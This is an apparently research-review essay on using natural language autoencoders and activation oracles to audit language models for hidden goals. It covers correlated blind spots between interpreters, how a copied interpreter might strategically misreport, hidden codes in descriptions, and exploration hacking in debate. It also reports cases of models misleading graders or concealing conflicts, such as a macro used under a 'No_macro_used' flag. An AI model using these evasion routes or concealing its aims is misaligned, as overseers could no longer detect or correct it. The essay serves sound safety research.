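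*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* offers three explanations for why a natural language autoencoder (NLA) may leave useful information out of its descriptions. First, the information may not be in the activations. This could explain why neither longer training nor changes to the NLA's design improved its descriptions of bloggers' ages, or helped it show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Second, the information may be there, but mentioning it earns no reward. Early in training, the descriptions became better at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible technique for a maths problem that the model had answered without written working. They later became worse at both, although the reconstructions kept improving. Training had probably replaced these details with others more useful for rebuilding the activation. Third, the NLA may not have learned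 to report the information yet. This seems to be the case for secret words and injected concepts, where scores rose for most of the training.

These explanations call for different remedies. More training should help an NLA that is still learning, but it can make the problem worse when the reward favours other details, and no interpreter can report information that is missing from its input.

### A word that was always there

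An interpreter's training data can also teach it to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B on the game of Taboo, each with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some versions gave helpful hints and others refused to reveal anything. The researchers then trained an activation oracle for each version and one for the original model. All the oracles were built on Qwen3-8B with the same training recipe and data, and differed only in which model supplied the activations.

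An oracle trained on activations from the "leaf" version became unusually bad at finding "leaf", though one might expect that training to make it a specialist at finding the word. The table gives results for versions that gave hints and were trained only on the game.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word found | Word or a close associate found |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
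| A version with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A version with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on the versions that refused, and differed less from one another. But each oracle's failure was clearly specific to its own word. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

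The word was still present inside the oracle that didn't report it. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a simple probe on the oracles' own activations to tell which of the five words the subject was hiding. For the "leaf" oracle, on prompts that asked for a hint, the probe was right 93% of the time at a late layer, compared with 20% for guessing. But when they used the same layer's activations to rank every word piece in the model's vocabulary, "leaf" typically came 8,788th, whereas it came third for the oracle trained on the original model. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's lost probability than undoing it elsewhere. Apparently the oracle still extracted the word but had learned during fine-tuning not to pass it on to its answer.

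Probes on the subjects' activations did even better, with accuracy above 98% in every setting. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the individual versions, because the training and test examples came from the same ones. Probes also need labelled examples, which the researchers had because they knew the five candidates, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown aim has no such list.

Bersia and Gaintseva do not identify the exact computation behind the failure. A plausible explanation is that the secret word left a trace in nearly all the training activations, but the correct answers never depended on it, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If that is right, an oracle could miss a hidden aim that is always active for the same reason. The evidence comes from one small model, five ordinary words and one training recipe, so it shows that such a blind spot can occur but not how common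 it is.

An NLA could in theory have a similar problem. Its reconstructor adds the same learned vector to every reconstruction, and that vector could supply any part of the activation that never changes. Training would then not reward the verbalizer for describing that part. The NLA for the Haiku variant found the hidden motivation anyway, perhaps because the motivation was more active at some tokens than at others.

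These results complicate the case for making an interpreter from the exact model under audit. The subject's weights helped with the invented Oxford study, but an interpreter trained on another model's activations could not have learned to ignore the subject's secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* found that NLAs built for four original models named the secret word of Taboo-trained versions at 14% to 27% of token positions. Subtracting the original model's activations, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did, also leaves a constant trace as the main thing to describe. An interpreter made from the original model works worst where the subject has changed most, so a careful auditor would want to use it alongside one made from the subject.

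### Summaries written by a predecessor

A model that supplies training labels can pass on its own idea of what is worth mentioning. Claude Opus 4.5 may have done so through the summaries used to start training Anthropic's NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt for these summaries "deliberately leads the witness", since they told Opus 4.5 to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about". They wanted the summaries to resemble the descriptions the NLA would later produce, and they accept that the method introduces unknown biases.

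The prompt hints at what those biases might be. It suggested ten types of feature, including grammar, style, genre, the logic of an argument and the likely next words, but none concerned the aims of the model reading the text. Opus 4.5 could go beyond the list, but the verbalizer probably began with a strong tendency to describe text, and the penalty for drifting from its early wording then helped preserve that tendency.

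Later training can add other content if that content helps rebuild the activation. It evidently did, since the finished NLAs described evaluation awareness and reward-model bias. The warm start therefore does not rule out reports about aims, though it may make them rarer or less direct.

The bias becomes a shared blind spot if the summary writer and the subject overlook the same things. If Opus 4.5 regarded a certain kind of flattery as ordinary politeness, its summaries would not single it out, and Opus 4.6, its successor from the same developer, might well regard it the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to limit such effects by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, so that Opus 4.5 would have no assistant character to second-guess, but they did not carefully study whether this worked. A developer could find out more by training a second NLA on summaries from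 another company's model and comparing what the two NLAs leave out.

Using another model's judgement to correct the descriptions can introduce another bias. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a judge model rewarded claims it could confirm and penalised claims it could show to be false. After brief training, the NLA made fewer false claims about the text but was also less likely to report an injected concept. When the researchers used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. Such a judge can confirm that a passage is about contract law but not that the model has an aim it never stated, so the training doesn't reward the NLA for mentioning that aim.

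### The choice of layer

Interpreters that share neither weights nor labels can still miss the same thing if they all receive activations from the wrong layer. In the Haiku variant, NLAs on a later layer described individual biases but never the idea of reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier research had not found features for the idea at later layers either. A sparse autoencoder at that layer would probably have missed it too, and an auditor might have taken the agreement between two very different tools as confirmation.

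The best layer to read depends on what the auditor is looking for. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. For six Taboo words, including "snow" and "ship", the NLA was more reliable on activations from earlier layers, which it had never trained on. It also reported concepts injected at layer 12 more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

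The researchers then trained an NLA that takes in 28 layers at once. It found more of the six words and more of the injected concepts, and it roughly matched or beat the original on the other tests. But its reward still depended only on rebuilding layer 24, so it may learn to ignore information from other layers that does not help it do so.

For activation oracles, Bauer and colleagues found that moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised the score on their benchmark by 0.025, and using five neighbouring layers raised it by about 0.05. These gains are averages over many tasks, so an auditor who needs one particular piece of information could gain or lose far more from the choice of layer.

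### What a second interpreter is worth

The natural response to a blind spot is to add another interpreter, and a short formula shows how much overlapping misses reduce its value. Suppose each of the two interpreters misses a share q of bad models, and let r be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one says nothing about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same models. Then:

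share of bad models that both miss = q² + r·q(1 − q)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the additional overlap from whatever the interpreters have in common. The table applies the formula to two interpreters that each miss 20% of bad models and never raise false alarms, assuming that 2% of all models are bad. A single clean report would then multiply the odds that a model is safe by 5, leaving a 0.41% risk that it is bad.

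| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first interpreter's misses that the second catches | Two clean reports multiply the odds of safety by | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 25 | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 8.3 | 0.24% |
| 1 | 20% | None | 5 | 0.41% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second interpreter is still worth having, since it removes about two fifths of the remaining risk. But a developer who assumed the misses were unrelated would claim a risk of 0.08%, a third of the true figure.

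Interpreters can look more independent than they are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an activation oracle and an NLA, given the same activations, produced answers with only a minority of concepts in common. This doesn't establish that each can catch what the other overlooks, because two long descriptions can differ in nearly everything they mention and still both omit the model's hidden aim. Their independence should be judged by how strongly their misses on bad models are correlated.

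### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most fail together is tiny. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

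Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version ran on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight versions failed.

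Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on difficult problems even when working separately. They asked the students which parts had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. In theoretical work, Eckhardt and Lee argued that nobody can simply assume that programs written from the same specification will fail independently.

Two interpreters' errors can be correlated just because some bad models are harder to detect than others. If half of all bad models are easy to detect and an interpreter misses 5% of those and 35% of the rest, it misses 20% overall. Two such interpreters with nothing else in common would both miss 0.25% of the easy models and 12.25% of the hard ones, which is 6.25% of all bad models. If their errors were independent overall, they would both miss only 4%. The correlation between their errors is about 0.14, even though neither interpreter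 has influenced the other.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used models from several companies, and 48 of their programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different agents did not reliably help. Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faults came from the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

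Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that, across 224 problems and twelve models, groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have given. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

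### Whether another family solves the problem

An interpreter from another family does not start from the subject's weights, and its developer can avoid labels written by models in the subject's family. But the developer probably trained it on much of the same web text and with similar methods. Large comparisons of language models suggest that these similarities, or something correlated with them, have a considerable effect.

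*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. This matters for audits because developers would naturally choose a highly accurate model as the outside interpreter.

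Adding more models gives rapidly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts such a figure into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

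Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent.

Newer models show an even stronger effect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across all six frontier models in the study, the correlation was about the same between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). It was only 0.07 between frontier models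 and small open models.

If interpreters that each miss 20% of bad models had a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 13%, and the second would catch only 35% of what the first missed. With a correlation of 0.07, both would miss about 5%. Small models make more errors, of course, so a fair comparison needs a version of the formula for interpreters with different miss rates, q₁ and q₂:

share that both miss = q₁q₂ + r·√(q₁(1 − q₁)·q₂(1 − q₂))

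The three frontier judges were wrong about 8% of the time and the small ones about 34%. Two frontier judges would therefore both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, and a frontier judge and a small one in about 3.6%. On these figures, a much weaker model catches more of a strong model's errors than another strong model does. It would also raise many more false alarms, so using a weaker model as a check suits an audit in which someone can review the cases it flags.

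It is not clear why strong models share so many errors. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a common form of reinforcement learning and found that their errors became slightly less correlated, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that kind of training does not seem enough to explain the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also finds correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judge, called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could be responsible, but so could unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters whose marks served as the correct answers.

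All these studies tested models on text, so they apply most directly to models that grade an audit's transcripts. Interpreters that read activations could make less correlated errors. An outside model that has learned to translate the subject's activations badly will make errors that there is no reason to expect from a copy of the subject. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between the errors of interpreters copied from the subject and those of independent ones on models with hidden aims. Until someone does, a developer has little basis for assuming that it is close to zero.

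Researchers can feasibly measure the correlation between two interpreters' misses while misses are common. With 50 deliberately flawed models and interpreters that each miss 20% of them, researchers should expect about two joint misses if the correlation is 0 and six if it is 0.5. This becomes much harder as interpreters improve. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures for software that must almost never fail. If each interpreter missed only 2% of flawed models, a test on 50 of them would show no joint misses about 98% of the time with a correlation of 0, and still about 60% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, both interpreters would miss about 1% of flawed models, which is 25 times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

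## Whether an interpreter would misreport on purpose

An interpreter with a blind spot leaves out a danger because it cannot describe the danger or has learned to ignore it. An interpreter might also leave out a danger because the omission serves an aim, which is strategic misreporting. A good record on harmless questions is little evidence against strategic misreporting, because a model with one thing to hide has no reason to lie about anything else.

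Barez and colleagues list strategic misreporting among the ways self-explanations can fail. They rate self-interpretation methods, in which they include activation verbalizers, as low in robustness to deception. They also describe a milder version that needs no hidden goal, in which a model trained to please users gives the explanation it predicts they will like. However, a dishonest subject is not enough to make a copied interpreter's report dishonest.

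### What it would take

A copied interpreter will misreport strategically only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The subject has something to hide, such as a goal that its developer would try to remove.
2. The disposition to hide it survives the training that turns the copy into an interpreter.
3. The copy recognises what its report is for.
4. A misleading report still scores well in the interpreter's training, which would otherwise tend to remove the habit.

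A subject could plausibly have something to hide, since models in experiments have sometimes strategically deceived people when they believed they were being evaluated.

When an auditor questions the subject directly, the disposition to misreport a hidden goal is still present, because the weights that encode the goal also produce the answer. The subject can usually tell from the question what the auditor wants to know. Unless the developer has trained it to confess, nothing in its training specifically discourages lying about the goal.

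Some invented figures illustrate how much protection a copy might add. The good interpreter in the earlier example flags 80% of models with a hidden goal and 5% of sound ones, so a clean report favours safety by 4.75 to 1. Suppose the disposition to hide the goal survives in half of the copies made from bad models, half of those copies recognise the audit, and half of the ones that do can mislead without losing much reward in training. Multiplying these fractions, one copy in eight misreports, which lowers detection to 70% and the ratio to about 3.2. If the subject interprets itself instead, and nine in ten subjects with a hidden goal lie about it, detection falls to 8% and the ratio to 1.03. An auditor should not rely too heavily on the multiplication, because a very capable model might meet all three conditions at once.

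### Concealment from users

The best evidence that a copy can reveal what its subject conceals is the NLA made from the Haiku variant's own weights, which described the variant's hidden motivation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on nine prompts, some as general as "What is your hidden goal?" and others likely to bring out an odd habit, such as a request for an omelette recipe. The descriptions generally used terms related to the motivation more often as the NLA was trained. Either training gradually weakened an inherited disposition to conceal, or that disposition never affected the descriptions.

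It seems more likely that the variant's concealment training never affected the verbalizer's descriptions. The researchers had trained the variant to conceal its motivation in conversations with users, so it may have learned only a narrow rule about what to say there. A verbalizer does not talk to users, and the variant was never rewarded for leaving anything out of a description of an activation. The variant aimed to score well with reward models, which gave it no obvious reason to mislead an interpreter's readers. A model that aimed to avoid detection by anyone would have such a reason, but the researchers did not test one.

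Other researchers have overcome this kind of concealment with small changes to a model's weights. *Split Personality Training* used an open version of the same auditing game, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The game's model never reported exploiting a bias when the researchers asked it to review its own responses. With the best set of extra weights switched on, it flagged 96.6% of the responses that showed a bias and 4.7% of those that did not. An ordinary Llama flagged 46.1% of the biased responses, so some signs were visible in the text. But the reviews written with the extra weights often referred to the invented biases, which the ordinary model had never learned about.

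Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single set of extra weights, called an adapter, across hundreds of fine-tuned versions of one model, so that each version would describe what its fine-tuning had taught it. They applied the adapter to AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they had been trained not to confess to. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time.

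The adapter also produced many false confessions. On two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of responses claimed behaviour of that kind, compared with 15.8% on similar models without it. One such claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model has the behaviour. Confessions could also be incomplete. The adapter raised the number of biases that the open version of the auditing-game model reported from 2 to 16 of 52, but the model never reported trying to score well with reward models. There is no sign that this omission was strategic, but an auditor who received only the list could not have told whether it was.

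Shenoy and colleagues also ran a test closer to copying an interpreter from a concealing subject. They took two AuditBench models that never admitted their behaviours under direct questioning and trained a new adapter starting from each. The models then reported their behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added only after the adapter was trained. The first two rates may be lower because some of the concealment survived the training, or because the adapter learned to treat a behaviour that was always present as normal, as Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles seem to have done with a constant secret.

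An auditor can avoid this problem by starting the interpreter from a version of the model that never learned to conceal. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports Taboo tests in which NLAs built for the original models received activations from versions with different secret words. When every version processed the same text, which contained none of the secret words, the NLAs named the right secret at 12% to 25% of token positions and another version's secret at no more than 2.8%. Anthropic's practice of starting NLAs from early snapshots may offer similar protection if the aim to conceal arose after the snapshot.

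### Recognising the audit

A verbalizer has few clues about its situation, since it receives one activation at a time and never the conversation, but its prompt makes the purpose fairly clear. The prompt for the Claude NLAs describes the verbalizer as a researcher "conducting an important investigation into activation vectors from a language model". It does not mention that the verbalizer is a copy or close relative of that model, but a capable copy might infer this, especially if its training data included published descriptions of NLAs. A developer could train a second verbalizer with a prompt that presents the task as data compression, and check whether its descriptions mention different things from the first verbalizer's.

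To hide an aim, the verbalizer would have to leave it out at every token where it might otherwise appear. It could do this without memory or a plan if the tendency were in its weights, but it would have many chances to slip. If it slipped independently at 2% of tokens, an auditor who examined 50 tokens would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one slip.

An activation oracle has a clearer signal for when to misreport, because the auditor's question may name the danger. Its training also does less to discourage lying about that danger, because the training questions do not concern hidden aims. An oracle that answered every training question correctly but lied about its subject's aims would still get a perfect score in training.

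### The argument from the reconstruction reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA may report honestly even when its subject would not. Asking a model whether it thought it was being tested works only if the model answers truthfully. A verbalizer is instead rewarded for how well the activation can be reconstructed from its description, so training favors describing as much of the activation as possible, even if the content reflects badly on the subject.

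Some evidence supports this. When the researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the pattern was too noisy to verify any single claim. NLAs have also described deception that a subject did not disclose. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros but used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's descriptions presented this as an attempt to mislead a grader, an intention the model's output never mentioned. Such cases show that an NLA can reveal deception, but not how often it fails to, because nobody can count the transcripts in which neither the output nor the descriptions revealed it.

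The argument is weaker for content that is small but important. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated left 20% to 40% of the variance in activations unexplained, so a good deal of what the activations contained never reached the reconstructions. What this means for concealment is an inference from the training objective, since no experiment has shown an NLA hiding something in this way. A description has limited room, so a verbalizer that leaves out one thing can describe another:

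reward lost by an omission = variance the omitted statement would explain − variance its replacement explains

Suppose a hidden aim accounts for 1% of the variance, and a sentence about the text's genre, written in its place, explains 0.8%. Leaving out the aim then lowers the explained variance by only 0.2 percentage points. If the replacement explained more than 1%, leaving out the aim would increase the reward.

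The reward also covers only the activations used in training. About 95% of the training text for Anthropic's NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. An aim that is active only when the model works as an assistant would seldom appear in such text, so the verbalizer would lose very little reward by never mentioning it. The verbalizer gets no reward during the audit, so its honesty there depends on how well its training carries over.

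Training does remove some kinds of misleading content. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes experiments with Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers tampered with the warm-start summaries. In one, they ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from all the descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. The same pressure would not correct an omission, which takes up no space.

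False statements lowered the FVE surprisingly little. In another experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were almost entirely false, though they usually quoted the end of the text correctly. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 after an ordinary warm start, although only 0.7% of its claims about the text were accurate. An NLA trained on just the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which described the final token, reached 0.67. A few accurate words about the end of the text may therefore be enough to get most of the reward, even if the rest of the description is wrong.

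These were small experiments on an old model, and even with the ordinary warm start, only 7.6% of the NLA's claims were accurate. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details, yet its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The false statements in the Qwen experiment were not strategic, but the reward did little to correct them, and it could not treat deliberate ones differently.

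### Hidden codes

A verbalizer could also hide information without losing reward by encoding it in the description in a form that the reconstructor could use but a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstructions became.

| Change to the description | What it would disrupt | Effect on the FVE |
|---|---|---|
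| Paraphrasing it | A code in the choice of words | Small drop |
| Shuffling its points | A code in their order | Small drop |
| Translating it into French | A code in the English wording or spelling | Small drop |
| Rewriting it to remove contradictions | Information in claims that conflict | Substantial drop |
| Summarising it in two or three sentences | Anything that needs the full length | Substantial drop |

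The small drops did not grow during training. The large drops may have grown late in training, but the changes that caused them remove real content, so the researchers do not consider them clear evidence of a code.

The results make it unlikely that these NLAs relied heavily on a code in the wording or order of their descriptions. They don't rule out a code that carries very little information, because losing it could account for part of a small drop. They also don't rule out a false description that the verbalizer uses consistently, such as Šekrst and Geld's "a wedding" for contract law, because it would survive translation into French.

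Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a code would probably emerge with enough optimisation, so a developer would need to repeat these tests for every new NLA. One proposal is to paraphrase the descriptions during training as well, using models from other families, before the reconstructor receives them. This would make a code that depends on exact wording useless. It would not discourage the verbalizer from leaving things out, and later paraphrase tests would be less informative because the NLA would have been trained to pass them.

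### Debate as an incentive for honesty

Developers could also try to encourage honesty through debate, in which two instances of a model argue about an answer and a judge's verdict determines their rewards. Each instance can gain by exposing the other's errors, even if they share the same weights and reasons to mislead. Buhl and colleagues base their alignment safety case on this incentive. Their case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, but two interpreters could in principle debate what an activation represents.

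In the version they use, called prover-estimator debate, one instance (the prover) breaks its answer into subclaims and the other (the estimator) gives each subclaim a probability. This is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets out the theory. As a rough illustration, suppose a prover supports a false answer with 100 subclaims, one of which is false. In older forms of debate, an opponent who could not find the false subclaim could not refute the argument. An estimator can instead give each subclaim a probability of 99%, which allows for one error somewhere. If the prover cannot tell which subclaim is false either, it cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong.

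Debate can make models honest only if they also look for winning arguments and use them. Two copies with a shared aim might both avoid certain arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One check they suggest is to hold one debater fixed and train the other further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that models explore properly, and they do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

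The judge's decisions also have to be reliable. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, as interpreters with access to activations would. But a human judge can only settle a debate that ends in something a human can check, such as a passage of text or the result of an experiment on the model. If two interpreters disagree about whether an activation contains an unspoken intention, their argument may never reach anything the judge can check.

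Even if all of this works, debate training limits only the share of answers that are wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their case to low-stakes settings, where serious harm would take many bad actions, and continue training during deployment to keep the error rate down. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.1% will make about one bad decision, which is acceptable if sabotage would take ten. But an audit for a hidden goal may depend on a single answer. An interpreter that is honest in 99.9% of its reports could still lie in that one, where a model with a goal to protect would have the most reason to lie.

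## Testing an interpreter against outside evidence

An auditor can use a report from an interpreter that may be unreliable if outside evidence can check it. Similarly, a detective can act on an unreliable informant's tip about where a weapon is buried, because digging will show whether the tip is true. The interpreter's blind spots and possible reasons to mislead matter less once outside evidence has confirmed its report.

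Barez and colleagues recommend four kinds of check for a model's reports about itself. Auditors can change the internal state that a report describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly, compare the report with the results of other methods, repeat the question with new wording and fresh samples, and test whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers have tried versions of all four on NLAs or activation oracles. Auditors can check claims about the text that the subject was processing more simply, by reading the text.

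### False claims about the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted confabulations by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims in the NLA's descriptions that could be checked against the text, and judged whether each was true and how specific it was. A description of a passage about Korean history, for example, might identify the theme (records of the Joseon dynasty), name a person or claim to quote a phrase. The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about details. Many of the false claims were near misses. One description referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of that dynasty that the passage did not mention.

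*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a likely reason in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Simple probes recovered specific facts from its activations only about a third as accurately as the general topic. A name or date mentioned in passing may be barely represented in an activation, and a verbalizer that has learned to write specific descriptions will then make up a plausible detail.

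The reconstructor does not reliably expose such inventions, even though a false detail should not help it rebuild the activation. In deletion tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it separated true claims from false ones only on average, and false claims related to the text helped it more than unrelated ones did. Dingeto tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by altering one specific claim at a time, and the reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic only 28% of the time when the activation did contain it. Even so, the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the gist of a description, so a good score for the whole description is little reason to believe any one detail in it.

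Repetition is a better guide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim made at the final token. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if a real fact about the passage influences all ten activations, while an invented name tends to change from one description to the next. But the ten descriptions are not independent, because a verbalizer that habitually describes odd coding tasks as tests may do so at every token.

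More training does not seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their NLAs trained. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and tracked an index that combined the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing faults. The index rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the input text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. Some of these claims may have been true of the model, such as a guess about the next words, but many were plainly false. One text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind a stage name. An NLA correctly described the text as giving someone's real name, but offered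 three names, all wrong.

Yet the same descriptions were useful. When Lek and colleagues gave another model only a description and ten possible continuations of the text, it chose the right one at least 96% of the time. They also used pairs of texts that share nearly all their words, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the start of training, the other model typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability with the right description as with the description of the other text in the pair. A few hundred training steps later, it gave the correct answer three to eleven times as much. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* similarly notes that a monitor choosing between rival accounts of what a model was processing can still reach the right one from a description full of false claims, if the true claims are the ones that separate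 that account from the others.

### The answer 491

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was surprising. In one case, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. Its instructions said that users could not see tool outputs, for security reasons, but also that it should report results accurately. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 told the user that the answer was 491 and did not mention the conflict.

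The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that it went back to this answer when it replied. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to check the first part of this account. This method estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output, based on how a small change in the feature would affect that output. The graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active while the model was still reading the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, the first more strongly. The graph is good support because it does not depend on the verbalizer's wording or knowledge of the world, and because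 it would have looked different if the model had not calculated an answer before calling the tool.

The graph does not show why Opus 4.6 did not mention the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed it while answering and had not planned to deceive, because the references to deception did not appear at earlier tokens. This conclusion relies on an absence of evidence from a tool that misses a good deal, so it deserves less confidence than the claim about the precomputed answer. An auditor could investigate further by changing the instructions to say that users can see tool outputs and checking whether the model then mentions the discrepancy.

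### Changing the description and watching the behaviour

Šekrst and Geld note that, for most of the field's short history, researchers have verified explanations by intervention. They change something inside the network and see whether its output changes as the explanation predicts. NLAs make this convenient because the reconstructor turns any text into an activation, including text a researcher has edited.

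Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", to which the model usually replied with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then did the following:

1. They changed the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese".
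2. They had the reconstructor produce one activation from the original description and one from the edited description, and subtracted the first from the second.
3. They added the difference to the model's real activation at the line break and let the model continue.

The difference serves as a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in some direction when added to its activations. A number α sets the strength of the push:

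new activation = original activation + α × (length of original activation) × (difference ÷ its length)

When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the researchers put the success rate at only about half, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A failed check of this kind is hard to interpret. Replacing the activation instead of adding to it had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an NLA for the layer in which earlier research had located the planning, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". The NLA may therefore have described Opus 4.6's plan correctly, but from a layer where changing the plan had little effect.

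A successful check is also open to doubt, because the edited text contained "mouse" and the vector might simply have made the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, built a steering vector from the edit and added it at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, the vector seems to have changed how the model treated the formula. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the original behaviour is brittle and that they could not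 reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

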